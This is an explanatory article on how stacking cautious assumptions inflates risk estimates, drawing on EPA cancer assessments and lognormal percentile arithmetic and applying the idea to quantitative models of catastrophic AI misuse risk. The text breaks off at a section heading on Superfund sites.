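# Compounding Conservatism and the Pressures to Overstate Catastrophic Risk

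## How a risk estimate is built and what makes it conservative

Risk assessment estimates how likely a harm is and how large it would be, often by multiplying a series of uncertain numbers. If an assessor sets each number cautiously high, the caution multiplies too, and the total can lie far above its expected value, the average of what the assessor thinks possible. This effect is called compounding conservatism, and it is an old complaint in the regulation of cancer-causing substances in the United States. Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), showed that multiplying five independent factors, each set at twice its expected value, gives 32 times the expected risk.

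Researchers have recently begun building estimates of the same form for catastrophic AI risk, the chance that AI contributes to mass death or comparable harm through misuse or loss of control. People now argue about these estimates as they did about the earlier ones, asking whether caution compounds in practice as it does on paper, who gains from high numbers, and whether different pressures can push the same estimate up and down at once.

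### A paper mill and a ransomware gang

Nichols and Zeckhauser describe three main steps in a cancer assessment by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). For a factory that emits a carcinogen into the air, the EPA estimates how much of the substance comes out, how much of it reaches people, and how much cancer a unit of exposure causes.

EPA's *Residual Risk Assessment for the Pulp & Paper Source Category* (2012) shows how a risk estimate is built. EPA asked every US pulp and paper manufacturer for its emissions data. It ran the data through a dispersion model, which simulates hour by hour how the weather spreads a plume, and took the yearly average concentration at the centre of each inhabited census block, an area of about 40 people. It then assumed that everyone in the block breathes that concentration for a lifetime of 70 years. To get the lifetime cancer risk, EPA multiplied the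 concentration by the unit risk estimate, which it defines as the upper-bound extra cancer risk from a lifetime of continuous exposure to one microgram of the substance per cubic metre of air. The chemical risk guide of RAIS, a risk assessment site at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, uses the same formula.

With invented numbers, the whole chain looks like this:

```
emissions   ×   concentration per tonne   ×   cancer risk per µg/m³
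20 tonnes   ×   0.1 µg/m³                 ×   5 in a million
            =   10 in a million over a lifetime
```

The estimated lifetime risk is 1 in 100,000 for each person exposed. EPA divides this by 70 to get an annual risk of about 1 in 7 million. If a million people breathed this air all their lives, the estimate would imply ten extra cancers over 70 years, or one every seven years. EPA separately reports the risk at the place with the highest concentration, which it calls the "maximum individual risk".

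Estimates of AI misuse have the same shape. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a study from the organisation SaferAI, multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm per success. One of their nine scenarios concerns criminal groups of about ten people who break into small and medium-sized firms, steal data, encrypt the rest and demand a ransom. Their starting values describe a world in which AI gives the criminals no real help:

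| Link in the chain | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance of technical success | not given for the whole chain | 6.4% | not given for the whole chain |
| Ransom per success | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Victim's recovery cost per success | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

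Multiplying the most likely values gives 2,000 attempts, 128 successful attacks and roughly $104 million of damage a year. The 6.4% success rate is itself the product of the probabilities of nine steps, from getting into the network (60%) to encrypting the files (80%), all of which must succeed.

To find what AI adds, the assessor runs the chain again with the values experts expect if the attackers have a model of a given ability. The increase is the uplift. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same formula. It subtracts the harm without AI from the harm with AI for each kind of attack, adds up the differences, and multiplies the total by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through an online interface and lower for restricted access, and it may be higher for a model that anyone can download.

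*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the research organisation GovAI, applies the method to a catastrophic epidemic that a lone attacker starts on purpose. The chain has six links: the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make a virus, the share whom the authorities would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, and the deaths if it does. Righetti estimates that the chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% a year to about 1% if AI systems gave enough help with laboratory work and planning and nobody took countermeasures.

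The two kinds of chain differ in how much anyone has measured. Mills can report their emissions, but ransomware groups publish little about their work and almost nothing about failed attempts. Murray and colleagues therefore had to estimate the 200 attempts a year from three rough calculations, which gave 150, 350 and 400.

### Assessment and management

Whether a lifetime risk of 1 in 100,000 is acceptable is a separate question from whether the estimate is correct. Deciding what to do about an estimated risk, given costs and values, is risk management. Guidance from ITRC, a coalition of US state regulators, lists social, cultural, ethical, political and legal considerations among the factors a risk manager weighs, none of which is evidence of how potent a chemical is.

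Regulators try to keep estimating a risk separate from deciding what to do about it. As Nichols and Zeckhauser explain, the separation stops officials from altering an estimate to fit a policy they already want. It also means officials need not accept a policy choice presented as a scientific finding, and it lets the public see who made which decision.

In practice, the line between estimating a risk and deciding how cautious to be blurs, because assessors have to fill gaps in the science. Nichols and Zeckhauser give the example of converting a dose in mice to an equivalent dose in people. An assessor can scale by body weight or by the surface area of the body. With mouse data, surface area gives a risk about 13 times higher. The studies available at the time offered little basis for choosing between the two methods, so EPA's choice of surface area was a decision about how cautious to be,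 although it looked like a technical step in the assessment. The officials at the top of the agency rarely learned the range of plausible estimates. They usually received only a "plausible upper bound", a figure that the true risk is almost certain not to exceed, even though the plausible lower bound was zero in most cases.

### Mean, median, percentile, upper bound

Much of the quarrel over cautious estimates comes down to which single number should stand for a whole spread of possibilities. Suppose an assessor does not know how potent a chemical is, and gives five possible values these chances:

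| Lifetime cancers per million people exposed | Chance that this is the true value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 4 | 25% |
| 32 | 10% |
| 100 | 5% |

The most likely value, or mode, is 1. The median, or midpoint of the probability, is 2. The mean, or expected value, is 10, which is the sum of each value multiplied by its probability (0.4 + 0.4 + 1 + 3.2 + 5). The 95th percentile is 32, because the true value has only a 5% chance of being higher. So 32 would serve as an upper-bound estimate, a figure that the true risk is judged very unlikely to exceed.

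The mean is five times the median, and half of it comes from the 5% chance that the chemical is very potent. Such skew is normal for risks, which cannot fall below zero but can be very large. The National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults* (1994), an appendix written by one member of an expert committee on behalf of some of its members, has a more extreme example. If the median is X and the standard error is a factor of ten in either direction, the mean is 14X and the 90th percentile is 19X.

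AI risk estimates are skewed in the same way. When Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how much AI would add to the ransomware scenario, the mean of the resulting distribution was above its 75th percentile. They also warn against multiplying best guesses, as the $104 million figure above does, because experts asked for a best guess tend to give the mode, and a product of modes is not the expected damage. Their remedy is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each link from its range, multiplies the values, repeats this many times and reports the spread of the results.

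Even careful reports can leave it unclear whether an estimate is a mean or a median. Righetti estimates that lone-attacker epidemics, with AI help, would cause 14,000 expected deaths a year, with a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000. "Expected" usually refers to the mean, but the accompanying chart marks the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, so 14,000 appears to be the median. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), a range that wide implies a mean about four times the median, which would be above 50,000.

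### Uncertainty and variability

Uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about a value, and more data can reduce it. Variability is a real difference between people, places or times. EPA's *Uncertainty and Variability* uses body weight as an example: weighing everyone in a study gives a better picture of how their weights differ, but does not make them differ less. EPA's *About Risk Assessment* uses laboratory rats to illustrate uncertainty. Toxicologists dose rats because they cannot dose people, and EPA often applies an extra "uncertainty factor" to allow for not knowing exactly how differently the two respond. EPA's exposure handbook advises assessors to keep uncertainty and variability distinct, following a 1994 National Research Council recommendation.

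"Worst case" can mean an extreme of variability or an extreme of uncertainty. The maximum individual risk is an extreme of variability. It is the risk to a person who, as Nichols and Zeckhauser describe it, is born and dies at the point of highest pollution and never leaves, even to go to school. Hardly anyone lives that way, though some people come closer than others. An upper-bound unit risk is an extreme of uncertainty. Leaving aside differences in sensitivity, a chemical is equally potent for everyone, so if the figure is wrong, it is wrong for everyone. EPA multiplies the two, and the product combines both extremes without showing how much comes from each.

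The ransomware chain also mixes uncertainty with variability. The assessors do not know the true number of groups, which is somewhere between 1 and about 40. The ransom varies among victims, because about 30% pay and 70% do not, and more research would not remove that variation. The $165,000 in the table is an average over payers and non-payers, and few victims pay close to that amount.

### What makes an assumption conservative

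The European Food Safety Authority's glossary defines *conservative assumption* broadly, covering both estimates that lean towards caution and estimates that describe a worst case. The National Academies appendix has a more exact description, in which the assessor deliberately picks a value that is more likely to overstate the risk than to understate it.

Even under the exact definition, a conservative estimate can be lower than the expected risk. In the five-value example, an estimate of 4 is conservative because it has a 60% chance of being too high and only a 15% chance of being too low, yet it is less than half the mean. People who argue about whether estimates should lean high often mean different things, either that an estimate should usually be too high or that it should not fall below the expected risk.

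To screen for short-term harm, EPA normally assumes that a plant's highest hourly emissions are ten times its average. When EPA checked this against records from industrial plants in Texas, most peaks were less than twice the average, the 99th percentile was 9 times the average, and the highest was 74 times. A factor of ten is therefore conservative but not a worst case. For the paper mill assessment, EPA had estimates of the actual peaks, so it used a factor of two instead.

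EPA ran the dispersion model on a single year of weather data, typically 1991, because it lacked enough usable files for more. EPA said this could make concentrations too low in some places and too high in others, so the choice adds uncertainty but no consistent bias. EPA also declined to model people's daily movements. Doing so would have lowered the estimates for airborne particles by about 25% on average, but EPA thought it might understate the exposure of the people who breathe the most. Leaving out daily movements is conservative if the estimate is meant for the average resident, but it may only avoid an underestimate if the estimate is meant for the most exposed one.

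### Risk tolerance and catastrophe

A risk estimate leads to a decision only when somebody compares it with a risk tolerance, the level of risk they are willing to accept. Some regulators and companies state theirs as a number, and aviation has one of the clearest tolerances. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites the US rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft.

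AI companies have been vaguer. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, wrote in its risk policy that it focuses on requests that pose a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the policy at 0% on whether it expresses risk tolerance fully in numbers, because it gives a severity without defining "non-trivial" as a probability. Nobody can tell, for example, whether an estimated risk of one in a thousand a year would count as non-trivial.

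Lawmakers have also set thresholds for severity. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, as Anterola and colleagues summarise them, treat a risk as catastrophic if it could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. SB-53 counts the damage from a single incident, while the chains above produce annual totals. The ransomware scenario could therefore grow tenfold and pass $1 billion a year without any one attack coming near the threshold. Righetti's epidemic would exceed the threshold thousands of times over if it happened, but in most years it would not happen.

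The links are hardest to fill in for that kind of risk. When Anterola and colleagues applied their formula to biological attacks, they judged that there was too little evidence for a numerical estimate and listed the missing data instead. They did not model harm from AI systems that automate AI research, which they link to loss of control and other dangers. For these systems, they proposed a threshold that depends on how fast AI progress is speeding up.

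## The arithmetic of stacking cautious assumptions

The factor of 32 in Nichols and Zeckhauser's example follows from the rule that the expected value of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their expected values. Setting one factor at twice its expected value therefore doubles the risk estimate, and doing so for five factors multiplies it by 2⁵, or 32. This result does not depend on how uncertain the factors are or on the shape of their distributions. Doubling each of ten factors would give an estimate 1,024 times the expected risk.

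Doubling a number is only mildly cautious, and Nichols and Zeckhauser thought each step could look reasonable by itself. When EPA estimated emissions, it often assumed that plants run at full capacity, though few do. When it estimated exposure to benzene from one type of chemical plant, it used weather data from Pittsburgh, where conditions that raise concentrations near the ground are common. When it estimated potency, it counted benign as well as malignant tumours in laboratory animals and relied on the most sensitive strain. An official could defend each of these choices and still end up with an implausible risk estimate.

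A group of decision analysts found their most dramatic example in perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid. They took three disputed choices in its risk assessment: whether to use a rat study or a mouse study, whether to convert doses by body weight or by surface area, and whether to assume that risk falls in proportion to dose or faster. Two options for each choice give eight possible estimates, and the highest was 35,000 times the lowest.

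The figure of 35,000 is the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest. It doesn't show where the expected risk lies between them, so it doesn't measure the size of the exaggeration. If each of the eight combinations were equally likely to be right, the mean would be at least an eighth of the highest estimate, and the most cautious combination would overstate the expected risk by at most a factor of eight. Equal chances are only an illustration, since nobody knew which combination was best. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) also cautions against averages of this kind. If one model predicts no deaths and a rival model predicts 2,000, neither model supports the average of 1,000.

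### Three 95th percentiles make a 99.8th

Assessors often choose an upper percentile for a factor instead of a multiple of its expected value. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) describes what happens when they do this for every factor. If the factors are independent and the assessor takes the 95th percentile of each, the product lies above the 95th percentile of the risk. How far above depends on the number of factors, their relative uncertainties, and the percentile the assessor chose.

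Bogen applied this to lognormal factors, whose logarithms follow a bell curve. Suppose there are n independent factors whose logarithms all have the same standard deviation, s. A normal score, z, is the number of standard deviations a value lies above the middle of a bell curve, and the 95th percentile has a score of 1.645. An assessor who takes the percentile with score z chooses a value whose logarithm is z × s above the middle.

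Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms, so the stacked estimate lies n × z × s above the middle of the bell curve for the product. That curve is wider than the curve for a single factor, but it is not n times as wide. The variances of independent quantities add up, which gives the product a variance of n × s² and a standard deviation of s × √n. Dividing the height of the estimate by the width of the curve gives its score:

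```
score of the stacked estimate  =  (n × z × s) / (s × √n)  =  z × √n
```

The estimate climbs in proportion to n while the spread grows only with the square root of n, because independent factors are rarely all high at the same time. For different starting percentiles, the stacked estimate lands here:

| Number of factors | Each at its 75th percentile | Each at its 90th percentile | Each at its 95th percentile |
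|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83rd | 96.5th | 99th |
| 3 | 88th | 98.7th | 99.8th |
| 5 | 93rd | 99.8th | 99.99th |
| 10 | 98th | 99.997th | 99.99999th |

Each 95th percentile has a 1 in 20 chance of being too low. The product of three of them has a chance of about 1 in 460, and the product of five about 1 in 8,500. An official who asked for a 95th percentile and received the product of five would have an estimate hundreds of times less likely to be too low than the one requested. Medians do not compound this way. A median has a z-score of zero, which stays zero when multiplied by √n, so the product of independent lognormal medians is the median of the product.

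The standard deviation s cancels out of the formula. The product of five 95th percentiles falls at about the 99.99th percentile whether the assessor knows each factor to within a few percent or only to within a hundredfold, as long as all five are equally uncertain. If their uncertainties differ, the score becomes z times the sum of the standard deviations, divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. If one factor has a log standard deviation of 2 and the other four have 0.3, the product falls at about the 99.4th percentile, because the wide factor supplies nearly all the uncertainty. *Limiting the propagation of error in probabilistic risk assessment*, an analysis of methylmercury from coal burning, reports that the most uncertain input controls the spread of the results and that adding better-known inputs hardly changes it.

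### How much too high

A percentile gives the chance that an estimate is too low but not how far it lies from more ordinary values. If a quantity is known to within 1%, its 99.99th percentile is close to its median. Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, therefore compared two measures. The first is the stacked estimate's percentile in a simulated distribution of the risk. The second is F, the ratio of the stacked estimate to the risk at the percentile the assessor chose for the inputs. If the assessor used 95th percentiles, F is their product divided by the 95th percentile of the risk.

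For the lognormal chain above, F is exp(z × s × (n − √n)), where exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. With five factors at their 95th percentiles, F is about 10 when s is 0.5 and about 94 when s is 1. The combined estimate falls at the 99.99th percentile in both cases. Cullen also applied the two measures to five published simulations and found that conservatism compounded dramatically in some and much less in others.

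An assessor can get a true 95th percentile for the total without stacking. *Application of probabilistic methods to address variability and uncertainty* gives a worked example for perchloroethylene and harms other than cancer, following a 2017 World Health Organization procedure. The 95th percentile is 1.89 times the median for one input and 4.3 times the median for the other. Multiplying these ratios would give a margin of 8.1. The procedure instead squares their logarithms, adds them and takes the square root, as one would with standard deviations, and the resulting margin is about 4.9. Dividing a central estimate of 0.37 parts per million by this margin gives 0.08 parts per million, the concentration that, with 95% confidence, would affect no more than one person in a hundred. The stacked margin would have lowered it to about 0.05.

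### When the mean lies above the 95th percentile

In 1989 Adam Finkel, then a fellow at the research institute Resources for the Future, replied to critics of conservative assessment. He accepted that the product of five estimates, each with a 5% chance of being too low, has much less than a 5% chance of being too low. But he thought that calling this a "cascade" of exaggeration could confuse probability with magnitude. Many of the uncertainties are skewed upwards, with a long tail of unlikely high values that can dominate the average.

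The lognormal chain makes it possible to check when this matters. The expected value of a lognormal factor is its median multiplied by exp(s²/2). The percentile with score z is the median multiplied by exp(z × s). Dividing the percentile by the expected value, and multiplying across n independent factors, gives:

```
stacked estimate / expected risk  =  exp( n × (z × s − s²/2) )
```

If s is small, z × s is the larger term and the stacked estimate is too high. But s²/2 grows with the square of s, so it eventually overtakes. For five factors at their 95th percentiles, the results are:

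| Log standard deviation of each factor (s) | 95th percentile of one factor, as a multiple of its median | 95th percentile of one factor, as a multiple of its mean | Five stacked, as a multiple of the expected risk | Five stacked, as a multiple of the true 95th percentile (Cullen's F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 33 | 10 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 306 | 94 |
| 2 | 27 | 3.6 | 633 | 8,900 |
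| 3.29 | 224 | 1.0 | 1 | 3.1 million |
| 4 | 721 | 0.24 | 0.0008 | 79 million |

When s is 0.5, the 95th percentile of a factor is almost exactly twice its mean, so the top row reproduces Nichols and Zeckhauser's example. As s increases, the ratio of the stacked estimate to the expected risk peaks at nearly 870 when s equals z (1.645), then falls. When s is 3.29, or twice z, the 95th percentile of each factor equals its mean, so stacking does not overstate the expected risk. When s is 4, the stacked estimate is less than a thousandth of the expected risk, although it is still at the 99.99th percentile and far above the true 95th.

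An estimate can be nearly certain to be too high and still fall far short of the average, because a small share of the possible values can supply most of the mean. The National Research Council's tables for lognormal distributions imply that the top 5% of possible values supply about a quarter of the mean when s is 1 and 99% of it when s is 4. In the latter case, an estimate set at the 95th percentile is below the values that supply nearly all of the mean.

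The National Academies appendix on plausible conservatism uses this to answer the cascade argument. If the 95th percentile of each factor is below that factor's mean, each additional factor makes the product less conservative relative to the expected risk. In the table's bottom row, the estimate for one factor is about a quarter of the mean, and each additional factor multiplies that ratio by about a quarter. According to the appendix, the 95th percentile equals the mean when the uncertainty is roughly a factor of 25 in either direction. This is close to the 3.29 in the table, since exp(3.29) is about 27.

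Finkel's example from real data was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. In a sample of 5,000 homes in Pennsylvania, the mean level was about 10 picocuries per litre (a unit of radioactivity in air). That was near the 80th percentile, because a few homes with very high levels pulled the mean up.

If the levels were lognormal, those two figures imply a median of about 2.4 and a log standard deviation of about 1.7. The 75th percentile, about 7.6, would be too high for three homes out of four. If cancer risk is proportional to the radon level, using that percentile would still understate the total number of cancers by about a quarter, because the total depends on the average level. With five independent factors as skewed as this one, multiplying their 75th percentiles would give an estimate at the 93rd percentile of the risk but only about a quarter of its expected value.

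The radon figures do not, however, support the stronger claim about 95th percentiles. On the same lognormal assumption, the 95th percentile would be about 39 picocuries per litre, nearly four times the mean, and stacking five such values would overshoot by a factor of several hundred. Radon levels also vary between houses, while most of the argument over cautious assessment concerns uncertainty about a single true value. The arithmetic is the same for both, but the length of the tail can be measured by surveying houses, whereas for an uncertain potency it is a judgement.

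### Why both sides can be right

The two sides were measuring different things, which the National Research Council committee named separately. The "level of conservatism" is the percentile at which an estimate falls, and the "amount of conservatism" is the distance between the estimate and the mean. Multiplying upper-percentile values of independent factors always raises the level, but the resulting estimate is above the mean only if the ratios of each value to its factor's mean multiply to more than 1.

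Finkel disputes the premise that values chosen by percentile must lie above the mean, but this does not refute the factor of 32. If an assessor sets five independent factors at twice their means, the result is 32 times the expected risk, however long the tails are. A stacked estimate can be almost certainly higher than the true risk and still be lower than the expected risk. Which of these two facts should worry a regulator depends partly on the ethical case for caution.

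The committee suggested a single figure that would satisfy both definitions, the mean of the highest 5% of the distribution. This figure is always above both the 95th percentile, because it averages the values beyond it, and the overall mean. For a lognormal risk, it is about five times the mean when s is 1 and almost 20 times the mean when s is 4. It can never exceed 20 times the mean, because the highest 5% of values cannot contribute more than the whole mean. The committee meant assessors to apply it to the final risk distribution. Applying it to each factor would bring back the compounding, even for long-tailed factors, because the figure for every factor would exceed that factor's mean.

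How often the exception applies depends on how wide real uncertainties are. Nichols and Zeckhauser reported that EPA's use of a 95% confidence limit for potency usually made the estimate two or three times the statistically most likely value. Treating that value as the median gives an s of about 0.4 to 0.7, where stacking overstates the mean. The National Research Council committee suggested, as an illustration, an s of about 2.3 for emissions calculated from generic emission rates, and the 95th percentile of such a factor is still three times its mean. Ordinary measurement uncertainty does not seem to reach the crossing point.

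Uncertainty about which scientific model is correct can be wide enough to put a factor's 95th percentile below its mean. The committee wrote that the choice of model could change a risk by a factor of 1,000 or more even with the same data. If the 95th percentile is 1,000 times the median, s, the standard deviation of the factor's natural logarithm, is 4.2. But an assessment with one such factor would usually have several better-known ones. If one factor has an s of 4 and four have an s of 0.5, the wide factor's 95th percentile is a quarter of its mean, but the other four 95th percentiles multiply to 16 times the product of their means. The overall product is about four times the expected risk. With two factors that wide and three with an s of 0.5, it would be about half the expected risk. A single wide factor alongside four with an s of 0.5 would bring the product below the expected risk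 only if its s were above about 4.5. Measurements at actual sites would be needed to tell whether real assessments ever contained uncertainties that large.

Assessors who avoid caution altogether can understate the expected risk. The committee noted that people commonly assume an error of a factor of 10 upwards balances an error of a factor of 10 downwards. But if a risk is equally likely to be 100 times higher or 100 times lower than 1 in 100,000, the average risk is about 1 in 2,000, fifty times the central figure. In a chain, understatement multiplies just as overstatement does. Multiplying the medians of five independent lognormal factors, each with a standard deviation of 1 in its natural log, gives about one twelfth of the expected risk.

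### Where the formulas stop working

All of these results assume independent factors, and real factors are often related. The National Research Council committee gave the example of two parts of a nuclear plant that both lack the same washer because the same newly hired worker assembled them. Positive correlation makes it more likely that several factors are high together, which raises the expected risk and makes a stack of high values less extreme. In the lognormal chain, if every pair of logarithms has correlation r, the score of the stacked estimate becomes:

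```
z × √( n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) )
```

With perfect correlation, the formula gives z, so five 95th percentiles make a 95th percentile. With a correlation of 0.5, they make about a 98th. Correlation can have a larger effect on the overshoot. For five factors with an s of 1, the stacked estimate is 306 times the expected risk if the factors are independent, but about twice the expected risk if their correlation is 0.5. With an s of 0.5, the same correlation reduces the overshoot from 33 times to about nine.

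Smith, Ryan and Evans (1992), in *The Effect of Neglecting Correlations When Propagating Uncertainty*, derived expressions for normal and lognormal inputs to help assessors decide when they can safely ignore correlation. Bukowski, Korn and Wartenberg (1995), in *Correlated Inputs in Quantitative Risk Assessment*, combined pairs of variables with four kinds of distribution and found that correlation made relatively little difference. The lognormal formula gives a similar result for a pair. With two factors and an s of 0.5, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the overshoot only from 4.0 to 3.6. But a chain of five factors has ten pairs, so a correlation that hardly matters between two inputs can remove most of the overshoot when every pair has it.

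Bukowski and colleagues found that the choice of distribution could matter much more than the correlation. This affects the formulas above, which depend on the lognormal tail. If each of five factors is instead uniformly distributed between zero and some maximum, its 95th percentile is 1.9 times its mean, and the stacked estimate is about 25 times the expected risk, however large the maximums are. The long-tailed exception cannot occur because a uniform distribution has no long tail.

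Often nobody knows how the factors depend on one another. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, by Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, reviews methods for calculating when the dependence is unknown. A crude limit requires no special method. The true product can exceed the product of five 95th percentiles only if at least one factor exceeds its own 95th percentile, and the chance of that is at most five times 5%. The stacked estimate therefore has at most a 25% chance of being too low, whatever the correlations and distributions, which is a far weaker guarantee than 1 in 8,500.

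Adding upper bounds overstates risk less than multiplying them does. Assessors add them to estimate the combined risk from several carcinogens at a site. Cogliano (1997), in *Plausible Upper Bounds*, examined four cases and found that, as the number of risks grew, the sum of their upper bounds became increasingly improbable but not misleading, in the sense of lying very far from the true total. For five independent lognormal risks of the same size with an s of 1, each 95th percentile is about 3.1 times its mean, so their sum is also 3.1 times the expected total. The ratio would be the same for fifty risks. The product of five such values is 306 times the expected product because the factors of 3.1 multiply. Cogliano concluded that assessors could adjust a sum of upper bounds downwards to get a more likely upper bound or even a central estimate.

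The last limit is that a probability cannot exceed 1. In the ransomware scenario that Murray and colleagues modelled, the 6.4% chance of success is the product of nine step probabilities, equivalent to about 74% each. An assessor who cautiously set every step at 90% would get 39%, six times as high. Even setting every step at 100% would raise the result only about sixteenfold. The number of gangs and the size of the ransom have no such ceiling, so they leave more room for exaggeration and long tails.

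A low probability leaves more room below the ceiling of 1, but the ceiling still matters if the uncertainty is extreme. For a lognormal risk of death with a median of 1 in 100,000 and an s of 4, the formula gives a mean of about 3%. That is roughly four times the 95th percentile of 0.7%, which seems to fit Finkel's argument, but about 87% of the mean comes from values above 1, which are impossible for a probability. The National Research Council committee advised assessors to cut off distributions at physically or logically impossible values. Counting every value above 1 as exactly 1 lowers the mean to about 0.6%, which is below the 95th percentile.

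## How far regulatory estimates overshot in practice

The best-documented test of this arithmetic is EPA's cancer work in the 1980s. Nichols and Zeckhauser went through the agency's procedure and estimated the size of the exaggeration at several steps. They got nearly all of these estimates by comparing EPA's calculation with another calculation, because counting actual cancers was rarely possible. For example, one EPA study of several dozen airborne toxic substances, which used all the usual cautious assumptions, estimated that together they caused fewer than 2,000 cancers a year. Americans were developing about 850,000 cancers a year at the time, so even 2,000 extra cases would have been too few to distinguish from ordinary variation.

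### The EPA cancer chain

When estimating emissions, EPA assumed that plants ran at full capacity, and it sometimes kept using old figures after better technology had cut actual emissions. It assumed that industry would use new dyes for 40 years, although the average dye stayed in use for less than a third of that time. In the late 1970s, it gave high priority to benzene from plants that make maleic anhydride, an industrial chemical, based on emission estimates about five times higher than its final ones. EPA corrected the estimates only after it had set its priorities.

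EPA estimated exposure for the same plants with the Pittsburgh weather data. Industry critics redid the calculation with each plant's local weather and concluded that EPA's figures were more than 50% too high on average. For groundwater, assessors tended to assume that waste facilities stood on permeable soil close to drinking-water wells, though most do not. They also assumed that nobody would discover the contamination and switch to another supply.

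The best-known of these assumptions is that a person spends their whole life at the most polluted spot. The average person lives near a given plant for about seven years, not 70, but the assumption may exaggerate exposure by less than tenfold. Finkel, who wrote the National Academies appendix on plausible conservatism, pointed out that people who move away from one plant may well move close to another that emits the same or similar carcinogens, so lifetime exposure may not be rare.

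Potency was the weakest part of these estimates. Regulators care about lifetime risks of 1 in 10,000 or less, which are far too small to detect in a laboratory experiment. According to Goodman and Wilson's *Predicting the Carcinogenicity of Chemicals in Humans from Rodent Bioassay Data* (1991), researchers typically give groups of 50 to 100 rats or mice the highest dose the animals can tolerate, or a lower dose that is seldom less than a tenth of it. Using these results to estimate the risk to a person who breathes traces of the substance required several choices, and EPA regularly chose the option that gave the higher estimate.

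Relying on the most sensitive strain creates a bias that grows with the amount of testing, because testing more groups is likely to raise the highest result. EPA also counted benign tumours, most of which never turn malignant.

Scaling by surface area instead of body weight multiplies the potency per kilogram by the cube root of the ratio between human and animal body weights. A person weighs about 2,200 times as much as a mouse, so the multiplier for mice is about 13. For rats, it is about six. In 1988, Travis and White suggested a compromise that takes the fourth root instead, which would cut the mouse multiplier to about seven. The National Academies describe this as roughly scaling by metabolic rate.

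The remaining choices concerned how to extrapolate risk from high doses to low ones. EPA assumed that risk falls in proportion to dose, so that a thousandth of the dose brings a thousandth of the risk. Almost all the rival models made risk fall faster. EPA also used the steepest low-dose slope consistent with the data at the 95% confidence level, rather than the best-fitting one. *Issues in Risk Assessment* (National Research Council, 1993) explains that this upper limit is always positive, even when the best-fitting slope is zero. EPA's method therefore assigned a proportional low-dose effect even to chemicals whose data showed no sign of one.

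Finkel defended the upper limit on statistical grounds. If 5 of 50 rats get tumours, the natural guess is that each rat had a 1 in 10 chance, but a group that small is only weak evidence against a chance several times larger.

| Step | What EPA used | How much higher the estimate came out | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions (maleic anhydride plants) | Early figures | About 5 times | EPA's own final figures |
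| Exposure (same plants) | Pittsburgh weather | More than 1.5 times, on average | Industry's calculation with local weather |
| Dose conversion | Surface area | About 13 times (mouse), 6 times (rat) | Body weight |
| Slope of the curve | 95% upper limit | Usually 2 to 3 times, occasionally several orders of magnitude | Best-fitting slope |
| Shape of the curve | Straight line | Often hundreds or thousands of times | Curves that fall faster than dose |

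Multiplying the numbers in the third column together would give an enormous number that describes no real assessment. The first two rows concern benzene, whose potency EPA estimated from studies of workers, so the animal conversion did not apply to it. The factor of five is a real error, because EPA's final emission figures were better than its early ones. But nobody knew whether body weight was a better basis for the animal conversion than surface area, so the factor of 13 shows only how much the two methods' results differ.

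### Perchloroethylene, benzene and cadmium

The 35,000-fold range for perchloroethylene reflects the same kind of disagreement. Scaling doses by surface area accounts for a factor of about 13, and the choice of animal and the shape of the dose-response curve account for the other factor of roughly 2,700. Both ends of the range are model outputs, so comparing them does not show how many dry-cleaning workers got cancer.

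Estimates of benzene's cancer risk differed even though human data were available. EPA's Cancer Assessment Group based its estimate on several studies of heavily exposed workers. Two other EPA analysts argued that the group had underestimated how much benzene some of the workers breathed, which would make each unit of benzene look more dangerous than it was. They also thought the group had wrongly counted deaths among workers who were outside the original study group or had been exposed to other carcinogens. They concluded that the estimate was four times too high. A physician retained by the industry argued that the group had set the normal cancer rate too low for one set of workers, and that the estimate was ten times too high.

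The benzene critics used EPA's data and its basic model, so their factors of four and ten come entirely from what look like details. Those factors don't show whether the straight line was right. That line ran from several hundred parts per million in the workplaces to several parts per billion in outdoor air, a drop of roughly 100,000-fold.

Richard Belzer, an economist at the White House budget office, reported in *The Peril and Promise of Risk Assessment* (1991) that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had based a proposed workplace limit for cadmium on an animal test that gave risks ten times higher than a good study of workers did. OSHA preferred the animal test because it controlled exposure better and could detect tumours in several organs. OSHA also tried five dose-response models, whose risk estimates differed by a factor of 100 at moderate doses. Near the proposed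 limit, two of them gave a lifetime risk of around 1 in 1,000 and two gave practically none. Belzer's office was a leading critic of the agencies' methods, but the tenfold gap is better evidence than most because one of the two estimates comes from people who had worked with cadmium.

### Superfund sites

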